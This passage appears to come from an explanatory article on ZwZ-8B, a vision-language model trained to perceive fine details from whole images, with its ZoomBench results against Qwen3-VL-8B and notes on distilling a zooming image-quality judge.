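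The resulting model, ZwZ-8B, was tested on ZoomBench, a set of 845 questions about small details. The table gives each model's accuracy in percent with the whole image and with only the relevant crop. The structure questions, which ask about the shape and layout of parts, are the closest to the problem of malformed hands.

| Model and view | All questions | Structure | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|
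| Qwen3-VL-8B, whole image | 37.9 | 37.4 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, crop | 63.1 | 74.2 | 48.0 |
| ZwZ-8B, whole image | 58.1 | 58.7 | 40.7 |
| ZwZ-8B, crop | 73.4 | 76.1 | 54.9 |

Training brought the model's accuracy on whole images close to the untrained model's accuracy on crops. The advantage of a crop fell from 25.2 to 15.3 points, so the model learned to get much of that benefit from the whole image, though a crop still helped. Wei and colleagues built the test with nearly the same method as the training data, which probably favours the trained model.

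A smaller experiment shows that the crops improved the training data. The model scored 41.0% on ZoomBench after training on 10,000 questions written from whole images, and 46.3% after training on questions written from crops. Drawing the boxes during training raised this to 52.9%.

ZwZ-8B averaged 81.9% on four other tests of detail using a single view, while the original Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 79.1% with a zoom tool. ZwZ-8B was also about ten times as fast as models that zoom. But the original model had no additional training, so this comparison doesn't show that a single view is as good as zooming for equally trained models.

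Wei and colleagues argue that a model can learn to do without zooming, as long as its images aren't shrunk first. They trained ZwZ-8B on full-resolution images, so a judge that works on shrunken images to save time may benefit less.

ZwZ-8B also got better at recognizing AI-generated images on two benchmarks, but none of these experiments involved distilling quality scores from a judge that zooms. Most questions in ZoomBench, like those in V* Bench, specify what to look for. A developer who distilled a zooming judge could test the student separately on images whose scores changed after the teacher zoomed in, since the student can miss defects and still agree closely with the teacher overall.
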